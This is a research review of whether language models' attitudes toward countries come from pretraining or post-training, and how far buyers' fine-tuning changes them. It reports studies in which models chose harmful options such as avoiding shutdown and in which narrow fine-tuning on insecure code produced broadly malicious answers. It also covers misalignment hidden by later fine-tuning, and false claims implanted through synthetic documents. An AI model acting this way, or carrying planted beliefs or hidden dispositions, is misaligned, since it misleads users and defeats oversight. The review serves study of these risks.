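Waight and colleagues chose China as their main case because the Communist Party's Publicity Department gives newspapers scripts to print, which makes its influence traceable. They used what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 articles that newspapers had apparently published on government orders, and 198,872 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. Only one of their six studies changes a model's training data and measures the effect.

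| Study | Method | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Open training data | Match web documents to state-coordinated articles | Descriptive |
| Memorization | Have commercial models complete phrases from those articles | Indirect evidence of what the models read |
| Continued pretraining | Train an open model on three different sets of Chinese text | Causal, in small models |
| Language audit | Ask commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English | Causal for the prompt language, correlational for training data |
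| Real users' questions | Repeat the language audit with questions that people had asked online | Same as the language audit |
| 37 countries | Compare answers in each national language with press freedom | Correlational |

The search of open training data covered about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public dataset built from web crawls. About 3.1 million of them, or 1.64%, shared long stretches of wording with state-coordinated articles. The share was higher among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, ranging from about 3% to 24%, while it stayed near the average for documents about soccer and the weather. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who filtered out official websites would miss most of this text.

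Companies don't publish their training data, so the team tested commercial models indirectly. It gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web text. The opening words of the state phrases had more possible continuations in CulturaX than those of the common phrases, so the state phrases were not easier to guess. The state media phrases were therefore very probably in the models' training data, though this alone doesn't show that they affected the opinions in the models' answers.

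The training experiment addresses that question. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- random Chinese web pages, after removing those that resembled state-coordinated media

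Each version was trained on up to 64,000 examples of at most 512 tokens (words or word fragments) each, or at most about 33 million tokens, which is very little compared with the original pretraining. Every version then received the same post-training on 6,706 instructions, nearly all in English. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model that had received only the post-training, and judged which were more favorable to the Chinese government.

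After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Training on random web pages also raised the rate above 50%, so part of the effect came from Chinese text in general. Unscripted news had a smaller effect than scripted news on similar subjects, which suggests that the government's wording mattered as well as the choice of topics. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

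These results are the best causal evidence for pretraining as a source of country preferences, because the experiment varied the text and kept post-training the same. The team got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B. The effect was weaker in English and much weaker for questions about other countries. The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favorable, not by how much, but rating each answer on its own put the three sets of text in the same order.

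The experiment differs from commercial training in ways that probably enlarge the effect. The team trained the models on state media last, and recent examples tend to influence models more. The team mixed no other text with the state media, whereas commercial training data includes such articles among a great deal of other text. To save computing power, the team also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

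### Chinese prompts and the 37-country comparison

If Chinese state media affect commercial models, the effect should be larger in Chinese, because a model's answers depend most on training text in the language of the question. Waight and colleagues asked the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers to hide their original language from the judges. For questions about China, nine research assistants picked GPT-3.5's Chinese answer as more favorable 75.3% of the time. For other questions, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

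The same pattern appeared in newer models when AI models served as judges, from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. It also held for 952 questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. Each company's larger model showed the larger gap. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the team reports on a companion website that the memorization, language and 37-country results also hold for the newest models available at publication.

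The team controlled the language of the prompt, so the language caused the difference. The experiment can't show where in training the difference arose, because Chinese text that no government scripted may also be more favorable to China, and a company may post-train its model differently in Chinese. The developer matters too. DeepSeek-R1 answered more favorably about China than GPT-4o for 99% of the prompts, in English as well as Chinese. Since both models answered in the same language, that gap must come from what the two companies did in pretraining or post-training.

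The last study extends the language test to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Models tended to describe countries with less press freedom, and their institutions and leaders, more favorably in the national language than in English. The pattern did not appear when the team asked about the United States or China in the same languages.

These countries also differ in ways other than press freedom. Turkmenistan and Tajikistan have little press freedom, but their languages also have far less text on the web than Swedish or Norwegian, and companies may do less post-training in them. Only ten of the 37 countries fall into the two lowest categories of press freedom. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state media in the training data is the explanation that best fits all of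 them. It is reasonable to conclude from this that pretraining text matters, but none of the studies compares its effect with that of post-training.

### Base models and their chat versions

Bladon and Bent made the comparison that Waight and colleagues left out. They tested seven open base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (weights), along with the chat version that the same company made from each. Three pairs came from Western companies (Mistral, Meta and Google) and four from Chinese ones (Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI).

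The test used 79 short scenarios with blanks for two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down and kills the crew. A blames a navigation error, while B calls the incursion deliberate. In separate prompts, the model picked by letter which country acted more justifiably and which acted less justifiably. The team filled the blanks with all 28 pairs of eight countries, in both orders, and ran everything in English, French and Chinese.

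A model that really prefers China should choose China on the first question and the other country on the second. The main analysis keeps only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the answers reversed like this in at least 70% of model-language combinations. Choosing scenarios by the models' answers could exaggerate the results, but every effect kept the same direction under a looser filter that kept 75 scenarios.

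The score is the log-odds of choosing China. The Chinese-made models scored as follows in English:

| Model (company) | Base | Chat | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 9B (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 7B (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 9B (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

All three Western models moved away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04, and ended at −0.96 (Llama), −1.01 (Gemma) and −2.77 (Mistral). Every base model except GLM scored between −0.73 and −0.15. Bladon and Bent call these scores near neutral, though all lean slightly against China.

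Qwen had the most striking result, a shift of 3.06 that multiplies the odds of choosing China by about 21. The figure of 18 in the abstract matches the chat model's final odds of roughly 18 to 1, not the size of the change. Qwen favored China most strongly against Japan and the United States, and least against Indonesia and Venezuela. The preference was as strong in routine disputes over airspace or trade as in disputes over sovereignty or internal affairs. A company rule about sensitive subjects would probably have produced a more uneven pattern, so the preference looks more like a general disposition.

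A system message telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible reduced its score on the first question from +3.09 to +1.37, or from odds of about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1. The effect was much larger than the one Salnikov and colleagues got by asking for an unbiased answer, but Qwen still showed a strong preference.

### How far the seven pairs support the claim

The evidence that country preferences come from post-training is strong for Qwen and weaker for models in general. Six of the seven models, all but Yi, moved toward their maker's country or region. If each direction were a coin toss, a result at least this lopsided would occur 12.5% of the time (p = 0.125), too often to rule out chance. A test that also counts the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032, but with only seven models, that result depends heavily on Qwen and Mistral.

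The GLM base model is a more serious problem. It already had strong preferences between countries, and post-training weakened them. Bladon and Bent suspect, but could not confirm, that Zhipu had mixed instruction data into this supposed base model, and they leave it out of the claim that base models are near neutral. If GLM is a true base model, it is a counterexample to that claim. If Zhipu did mix in instruction data, GLM's shift doesn't measure the effect of post-training and shouldn't count among the six shifts toward a model's maker. Excluding it leaves five such shifts among the remaining six models and raises the coin-toss probability to about 22%.

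Mistral's scores are also hard to interpret. The test works only if a model is likely to answer "A" or "B", and most of the models almost always did. The Mistral base model gave those two answers a combined probability of 0.04%, and the English chat version 9%. Each score is therefore a ratio between the probabilities of two answers that the model would rarely give. The finding that Mistral favors France only when the prompt is in French is hard to interpret for the same reason.

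The main uncertainty is whether the other base models learned preferences that a multiple-choice question doesn't bring out. Bladon and Bent say they can't tell whether post-training creates a bias or makes an existing one visible to their test, although their title, *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, is more definite.

In a follow-up test, the chat models had to explain their reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing. Qwen then picked China and the other country about equally often, because it tended to answer "B" whichever country was listed second. Its preference for China remained only in the underlying probabilities, at +0.84. Mistral and Gemma chose against China more often than not. An analyst who reads a model's finished text might therefore notice less bias from Qwen than the headline figure suggests, and more from Gemma.

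### Evidence from other tendencies

Several research teams have studied where model tendencies unrelated to countries come from. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied cognitive biases such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer toward it. They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets, one associated with each model. They trained each model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds, and measured 32 biases in every resulting model.

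Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared their instruction data. On a standard measure of how well the models separate into groups, where 0 means no separation and 1 is perfect, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Pretraining mattered more, but both scores are low, so it did not determine the pattern. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, which could account for some of the similarity between models with the same pretraining, although the result held in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained. The controlled experiment swapped only instruction data. It did not test training on people's preferences between answers, a stage where a company might well influence how its model treats countries.

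Preference training can create a tendency that was absent before. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) followed OLMo 3 models, whose developer publishes a copy from each stage of training. In the ordinary chat model, a preference for harmless options stayed flat through instruction training, then jumped when the developer trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. A related model built for reasoning went through the same stages but never acquired the preference. The developer had ranked that model's answer pairs by the quality of reasoning rather than the assistant's conduct, so what the pairs rewarded seems to matter more than the training stage.

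In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), post-training may have had the opposite effect. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each ran a country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. About 7% of the actions chosen by GPT-4-Base, which had no training on human feedback, were nuclear. For the four models with such training, the share was about 0.2% or less, and GPT-4 never used a nuclear weapon.

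Not every model trained with human feedback escalated less than the base model, however. GPT-3.5 had this training, and its average escalation score was slightly higher than the base model's in all three starting scenarios (20.9 against 19.1 in the neutral one). Some of the base model's nuclear attacks may also have been erratic because it had never been trained to follow instructions. The countries had colors for names, so the wargame doesn't test for preferences between real countries.

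In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) estimated the positions that training documents took on eight policy issues, including an open foreign policy, and compared them with the positions of the models trained on those documents. In OLMo 3, the correlation was already 0.91 to 0.92 for the base model and rose to 0.96 after instruction training. The base model leaned the same way as the later versions on every issue, though less strongly.

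This supports an early origin, but it can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. The data from both stages leaned in the same direction on all eight issues, so a model that matched one would also match the other. The post-training data were more one-sided. The instruction set had about six left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, compared with fewer than two in OLMo's pretraining text. It also favored an open foreign policy significantly more strongly.

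Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, suggest how both sides could be partly right. They asked models to make thousands of arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly, and then placed each choice in 30 everyday situations. One OLMo 3 model chose the monarch every time in the initial questions and in 93% of the situations. When asked for a random number, it chose 42 in 73% of its initial answers but in only 13% of the situations.

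The team calls a preference deep if it persists when the situation changes and shallow if it doesn't. Deep preferences affected 9.8% of the questions in the OLMo 3 base model and 12.6% at the end of post-training. Shallow ones rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Post-training therefore added many preferences, most of which depended on how the question was put. The most robust preferences were also the most likely to match the base model's preferred answer. If country preferences behave the same way, a test with one fixed wording would overstate the role of post-training.

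Bladon and Bent partly guarded against this by testing three other wordings of the question, and Qwen's and Mistral's preferences kept the same direction under all three. They did not change the situation as much as Vo and colleagues, who, for example, asked for a summary or a forecast about the same incident.

### How both findings could be true

The two papers measured different things. Waight and colleagues asked mostly about China's political system and leaders, the subjects that its state media cover most. Bladon and Bent asked who was right in invented incidents, and their scenarios avoided Taiwan, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Tiananmen. Few newspaper articles would contain information about whether China or Canada behaved better in an invented airspace dispute. State media could therefore strongly affect a model's answers about China's politics while having almost no effect on its judgments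 of invented incidents.

Both papers measured a model's approval of a country, not its expectations about what the country will do. Those expectations are the most important part of a geopolitical prior for threat assessment, and their origin remains largely untested.

The amount of text also differed. Waight and colleagues used only the chosen documents in the added training, whereas state-coordinated text is a small share of the Chinese portion of ordinary web data. This could explain why the base models in the other paper look neutral, but it explains less about Qwen. Its base model scored close to zero in both Chinese and English, although Bladon and Bent describe its pretraining data as mainly Chinese. If state media in pretraining were enough to make a model favor China in such disputes, Qwen's base model should have done so at least slightly.

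The Chinese results nevertheless give some support to the view that the preferences come from pretraining. All seven base models moved toward China when the prompt was in Chinese, by 0.32 log-odds on average. The chat models moved by 0.52 on average, but the difference is well within chance, so most of the language effect may exist before post-training. However, an AI model translated the scenarios in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, and the style alone may have prompted more favorable answers. Even then, the base models would have had to learn from their training text what usually follows such writing.

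A third possibility is that pretraining supplies associations and post-training determines which of them affect the answers. Bladon and Bent's test with invented countries fits this account. Qwen's chat model favored the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong and disfavored the English-sounding Bretherland. Probably no one at Alibaba wrote training examples about Zhaodong. The model had probably learned from ordinary text what Chinese names sound like, and post-training then attached a preference to that knowledge.

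In their training experiment, Waight and colleagues gave every version of the model the same post-training, which had no evident connection with Chinese politics. The versions still answered differently because of their earlier pretraining text. When the team translated the post-training instructions into Chinese, the state media in that text had a weaker effect. The effect of pretraining text can thus depend on the post-training that follows, even when the content of the instructions stays the same.

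On present evidence, pretraining text probably accounts for much of the difference in country preferences between languages, and post-training probably accounts for most of Qwen's preference for China when prompted in English. Experiments have not shown that either explanation holds for commercial models generally.

### An experiment that would decide

A direct test would vary both pretraining and post-training. Researchers would pretrain the same model twice, on two bodies of text that differ only in how they cover a particular country. Text S would include that country's state media, and text N would replace it with other articles on the same events. The researchers would then post-train each base model separately on two datasets, 1 and 2, from companies whose chat models treat the country differently. The three explanations predict different results for the four kinds of finished model.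 The table illustrates these predictions with invented log-odds in favor of the country.

| Finished model | Preference comes from pretraining | Preference comes from post-training | Post-training brings out what pretraining taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text S, set 1 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Text S, set 2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Text N, set 1 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Text N, set 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decisive figure is the interaction, which measures whether the effect of post-training depends on the earlier text:

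interaction = (S1 − S2) − (N1 − N2)

It is 0 in the first two columns and +2 in the third. Real results would probably be a mixture, and the same four numbers would show the proportions. Each combination would need at least three runs with different random seeds, because Itzhak and colleagues found that some biases varied considerably between seeds.

The test must also work equally well on base and finished models, and a multiple-choice test may not. Researchers could instead give the model a report of troops near a border and compare the probabilities of two continuations, one in which the movement is an exercise and one in which it is the start of an attack. This test would suit a base model, and it would measure an expectation about a country's conduct instead of approval of it. Researchers should run it in English and in the country's own language, and include invented countries as controls.

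Itzhak and colleagues rejected a similar design as unrealistic because full pretraining is expensive. A cheaper version would add the two bodies of text through continued pretraining, as Waight and colleagues did on a single graphics processor. It should mix the state media with other text in several proportions, so that the model doesn't just repeat the last text it was trained on. The post-training sets should include preference data as well as instructions, because OLMo 3's preference for harmless options appeared during preference training.

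A buyer could use the result to decide what to test and when. If preferences come mainly from pretraining, an audit of one model would be informative about others built on the same base. A large interaction between pretraining and post-training would make such an audit much less useful, because new post-training could bring out a preference that the previous version had never shown.

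## How much fine-tuning changes what pretraining taught

When a defense office fine-tunes a commercial model, the training may overwrite the model's existing assumptions about a country, leave them unchanged, or shift them by accident. Researchers have observed all three outcomes, though mostly with subjects other than countries.

### What the buyer's training does to the weights

Most of a language model's weights belong to large matrices, tables of numbers by which the model multiplies its internal representation of a text. In full fine-tuning, the training algorithm can adjust every number in every matrix. This takes a lot of memory for a large model, so developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead, as Waight and colleagues did. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and learns a correction, the product of two much thinner matrices:

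W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 32, B has 4,096 rows and 32 columns, and A has 32 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% as many as W. The product BA can alter every entry of W, but only in 32 independent directions. As long as the office stores the adapter separately, it can leave out BA to recover the original model and ask the same question with and without the adaptation.

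A developer can also add a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

total loss = task loss + β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The loss is the number that training reduces. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the starting model's, and β sets how much that distance counts. Suppose a model starts out treating a certain kind of troop movement as 70% likely to be hostile, but only 30% of the cases in the buyer's training data were hostile. Enough training without a penalty takes the model to 30%. With β at 1, it settles at about 51%. Developers use such penalties to preserve a model's general abilities, but the penalties also preserve unwanted priors. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on pairs of better and worse answers, has a similar restraint built in. These penalties normally apply only to the prompts in the training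 set, so they don't guarantee that answers to other questions will stay the same.

### Why doctrine and report formats carry little signal

Fine-tuning makes larger corrections when the model's prediction was more wrong. If the model gave the right next word a probability of p, the correction to that word's score is proportional to 1 − p. For example, if the model gives a 2% probability to the heading an agency uses for its key judgments, this factor is 0.98. Once the model has learned the heading and gives it 99%, the factor falls to 0.01. Fine-tuning on finished reports therefore consists largely of corrections to headings, abbreviations, order and tone.

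A model begins fine-tuning with some probability that a particular state's troop movement is hostile. In one training example, a cable reports that 40 rail wagons have arrived at a station, and the model has to summarize it in one sentence. The correct summary is the same whether that probability is 30% or 70%, so the loss doesn't depend on it, and training on the example doesn't push it up or down. Doctrine has much the same limitation, because a manual on how another army fights describes what a brigade does after the order to attack, not how often that order comes.

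Some finished reports contain judgments about intentions, but these make up a small part of the text. Suppose an office trains a model on 5,000 reports of 400 words each, and 50 of them judge whether a particular state means to attack. If each judgment rests on one word, such as "likely" or "unlikely", those words make up one in every 40,000. They would also teach the model what the agency believed rather than what happened. If analysts wrote "likely" in 40 of the 50 reports, training would pull the model toward "likely" even if most of the military movements they assessed turned out to be exercises. The Pentagon's plan to train models on classified assessments would carry the same risk.

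Fine-tuning can change q even without a training signal for q. The same weights produce the headings and the judgments about countries, so correcting one can disturb the other.

### Drift back toward pretraining

If pretraining has a lasting effect on a model, later corrections might wear off. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this tendency elasticity. The paper treats a language model as a file compressor with limited capacity, since predicting text well and compressing it well are mathematically equivalent. The model must fit both a huge pretraining collection and a small alignment set (the examples that teach it to behave as its developer wants). When it is trained on new data, its fit to the alignment set worsens faster than its fit to the pretraining collection, roughly in proportion to the ratio of their sizes. If the pretraining collection is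 1,000 times as large, the fit to the alignment set worsens about 1,000 times as fast. The proof assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data and a model that learns all of it together, whereas companies train in stages.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and saved three successive copies of each. They trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and almost 0.1. But the two directions used different answers as targets, and some answers are easier to predict than others, so the difference in loss may partly reflect the choice of answers rather than a pull toward pretraining.

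In a second experiment, on behavior, the team trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Automatic classifiers scored the models' output. Models given more of the first training started the second with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline slowed after the initial drop. The rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual training examples. It attributes most of the rebound to examples where the aligned model's predictions differ most from the new target.

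Elasticity would affect a country preference differently depending on whether it came from pretraining or post-training. A suspicion of some state, learned from web text and suppressed by post-training, could return after the buyer's fine-tuning. Qwen's preference for China, which Bladon and Bent traced to post-training, should fade. But Ji and colleagues produced the rebound by training models toward the opposite behavior. Fine-tuning on report templates doesn't push a country preference in either direction, so the result may not carry over.

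In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effects of pretraining text outlast later training. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. They trained some models on extra synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI system behaved well or badly in a high-stakes situation. The test described such situations and offered two actions, one of them harmful but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown.

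| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on bad conduct | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on good conduct | 9% | 6% |

*Share of harmful choices by the base models.*

All the models then went through identical post-training, with about 4 billion tokens of conversations followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the ordinary model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about good conduct. Tice and colleagues note that their post-training safety data mostly concerned misuse by users, such as toxic requests, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. The pretraining effect may have lasted partly because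 so little of the later training dealt with those behaviors. Doctrine training is similarly mismatched with country priors.

The extra documents on bad conduct had a less predictable effect. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout pretraining made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary model, possibly because post-training removes conduct more easily when pretraining included many examples of it. When the team added such documents only near the end of pretraining, the increase in harmful choices lasted. The lasting effect of hostile web text about a country might therefore depend on when it appeared in pretraining.

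In an appendix, Tice and colleagues trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models made harmful choices about as often as they had after post-training, and did not drift back as Ji and colleagues would predict. This experiment is the closest of these to fine-tuning on report formats, and it suggests that such training leaves both a model's biases and the developer's corrections roughly as delivered. The evidence comes from small models, one training run for each kind of text, and direct questions in English about AI rather than countries.

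Training on a subject late can change a model a good deal. When Tice and colleagues added documents on good conduct only in the last 1% of base training, using about a tenth as many as in the full version, the finished model scored within two percentage points of the one trained on them throughout. This result may not apply to an agency that continues pretraining a finished assistant on its own large archive. The team post-trained every model after adding the documents, and a buyer usually can't repeat the developer's post-training.

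### How deeply a model can learn a new fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a finished assistant, Llama 3.3 70B, as a buyer would. They tried to make it accept 24 false claims, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each claim, the team generated 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, from an imaginary world in which the claim was true. It then trained a LoRA adapter on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the model brought up the claim in answer to unrelated questions.

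The team tested what it called belief depth in several ways:

- **Indirect tasks.** After training a model to accept that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's equipment budget.
- **Pressure.** They told the model that its training had included something false, or had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.
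- **Internal probes.** They trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity, then applied them to the implanted claims.

Plausible false claims passed most of these tests. The model used them in indirect tasks, defended them in debate and represented them internally much as it represented true statements. Giving a different model more time to reason made almost no difference. Absurd claims held up less consistently. For example, one model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. A stricter probe could identify most of the implanted claims, but not the most plausible ones.

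The team also tried stating each claim in a system prompt instead of training the model on it. The model used the claim in indirect tasks about as readily as it did after training, but often abandoned it under pressure. A system prompt that states a corrected base rate for some country might therefore work in routine drafting but fail once an analyst disputes the rate or a retrieved document contradicts it.

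A buyer could probably use the same method to implant a narrow claim about a country, such as that its troops have always gone home after spring exercises. A low-rank update is evidently enough to do this. But the method took 40,000 documents about each claim, and the team studied isolated facts, not connected systems of belief or values. An assumption about how far a government can be trusted affects the interpretation of thousands of separate reports, and nobody has shown that synthetic documents can replace it as cleanly. The method also works whether or not the claim is true, so an agency that trained a model on a mistaken assessment could end up with one that repeats the mistake even when challenged.

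### Removing Chinese censorship from DeepSeek-R1

In early 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the company identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 user prompts in several languages that had triggered censored responses. It then trained the model on factual answers but did not disclose their sources. In an eWeek example, the original model responded to a question about Nvidia's stock by restating China's claim to Taiwan, while the retrained model gave a financial analysis.

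Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes a test of more than 1,000 questions in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges estimated how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitized answer. By this measure, Perplexity considered the censorship removed, and it reported no loss of ability in mathematics or reasoning. But the questions were direct ones about sensitive subjects, and a model that discusses Tiananmen freely can still give too much credence to Beijing's statements about a naval exercise, or too little if the retraining overcorrected.

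R1's censorship also seems to have been added late in training, which may have made it easier to remove. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 censored. V3 censored only about 13% of them. Selecting prompts this way was bound to make V3 look more open than R1, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. R1 1776 is therefore better evidence that buyers can undo a developer's post-training than that they can undo pretraining.

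*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters. The model performed well at full precision, but when it was quantized, with each weight stored as an 8-bit integer to save memory, it again refused topics in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. A possible reason, which the paper did not establish, is that retraining had changed many weights by less than the rounding step. If the weights in a matrix run from −0.5 to 0.5, the 256 available values are about 0.004 apart, and rounding usually erases a change of 0.001.

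The 70B models started as Meta's Llama 3.3, an American model, so the refusals probably came from DeepSeek's fine-tuning rather than from pretraining. Perplexity's later fine-tuning had apparently hidden them, and quantization brought them back. A defense buyer who starts from a model that several companies have adapted could inherit dispositions from any of those companies.

### Side effects on unrelated subjects

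Fine-tuning can also change behavior that the training data don't cover. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws without pointing them out. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were harmful or malicious, such as praising Nazi ideology or claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time.

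Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the model learned something about the apparent intent behind the answers, not just their content. A base model developed the problem too, so it does not require post-training. The pretraining in Tice and colleagues' experiment did not reliably protect against it. All four of their main models, including the one pretrained on examples of good conduct, became misaligned after fine-tuning with rank-32 LoRA adapters on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

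The effect of fine-tuning still depends on the starting model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal activity on a set of questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict differences in alignment scores on the same questions afterward. This fits a view of fine-tuning as adjusting structure the model already has.

None of these studies measured attitudes toward countries. A defense buyer would face a comparable risk if it fine-tuned a model on exercises in which the same state is always the aggressor and its foreign ministry always lies. The model might learn to distrust that ministry, or foreign ministries in general. The low-signal argument wouldn't apply here, because it concerns data that don't vary with the assumption in question. One-sided exercises do carry a signal, even if their writers meant only to teach report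 writing.

Such side effects may also be hard to see. Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when a question's format resembled the training data, for example when the answer had to be written as Python code. A model trained on a report template could behave normally in a chat window but differently inside the template. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues found that later, harmless fine-tuning hid misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the original training.

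### Ukrainian and Russian versions of one model

Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested Google's Gemma 3 12B and three models that other developers had fine-tuned from it on claims about the war in Ukraine. Lapa and MamayLM were adapted for Ukrainian, and Saiga for Russian. Each of the ten questions paired a Russian government narrative with the account that the researchers considered well documented, on subjects such as Crimea and the killings in Bucha. The model had to divide 100% between the two. The researchers asked the questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and requested either a structured analysis or a short conversational answer.

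In the Russian-language analyses, Gemma gave the documented accounts an average of 70%. The Russian-oriented Saiga gave them 78%, and Lapa, adapted for Ukrainian users, gave them only 50.5%. On the claim that Ukraine has a Nazi regime, Lapa gave the documented account 30% and Saiga gave it 95%, although both listed much the same facts. Saiga labeled the Russian arguments propaganda, while Lapa treated them as historical arguments of equal standing. Lapa's average was below that of the four models by 18.5 points in Russian, about 12 in Ukrainian and about 10 in English.

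Kamińska and Klynina conclude that national adaptation doesn't reliably make a model resistant to an adversary's disinformation. The results support this, but they don't show that Ukrainian adaptation generally backfires. MamayLM was also built for Ukrainian users, and it averaged 77.5% in the Russian analyses, almost the same as Saiga.

The researchers suspect that Lapa's training data contained little political argument, and that its answers in Russian therefore came from what Gemma had learned in pretraining. But Gemma itself scored 70%, almost 20 points higher than Lapa, so Gemma's pretraining can't by itself explain Lapa's score. Either Lapa's data did cover these subjects, or training on other material shifted its answers by accident. Deciding between these explanations would require examining the training data, which the study did not do.

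Some answers survived fine-tuning. In the Russian analyses, all four models gave 75% to the documented account of Crimea's annexation, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of legal writing on the subject. Two of the models produced identical text, which is either strong evidence of persistence or a reason to check the experimental set-up. Lapa's answers about Bucha also never fell below 60%.

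The scores depend heavily on the form of the question. When asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma wrote that the evidence for this was stronger but gave it 35%. In the conversational version, it gave 75%. The team ran every prompt five times, but with settings that remove randomness, so the repeats don't show how different wording would change the scores. The study covers ten narratives from one war and one base model. It gives reason not to trust a model's national label, but its averages are too uncertain to rank the models. It also measures acceptance of claims about the past, so a model that rejected every Russian narrative could still misjudge what Moscow will do next.

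### Published military models

*EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) presents a version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b fine-tuned on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. Its developers wrote four tests, on combat arms, combat medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. The small model matched or beat GPT-5 on these tests, with two exceptions. Its scores on general benchmarks of science, reasoning and truthfulness did not drop significantly, apart from one mathematics test at the lowest reasoning setting.

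The paper's abstract lists no test of how the model treats different countries, before or after fine-tuning. It's also unclear whether anyone has published such a test for Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale AI adapted for national security users. The general benchmarks show that EdgeRunner kept the original model's abilities, but they don't test how it treats different countries. Two models with equal science scores can start with very different estimates of how likely a given state is to attack.

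A before-and-after comparison could express persistence as a ratio:

share retained = country gap after fine-tuning ÷ country gap before

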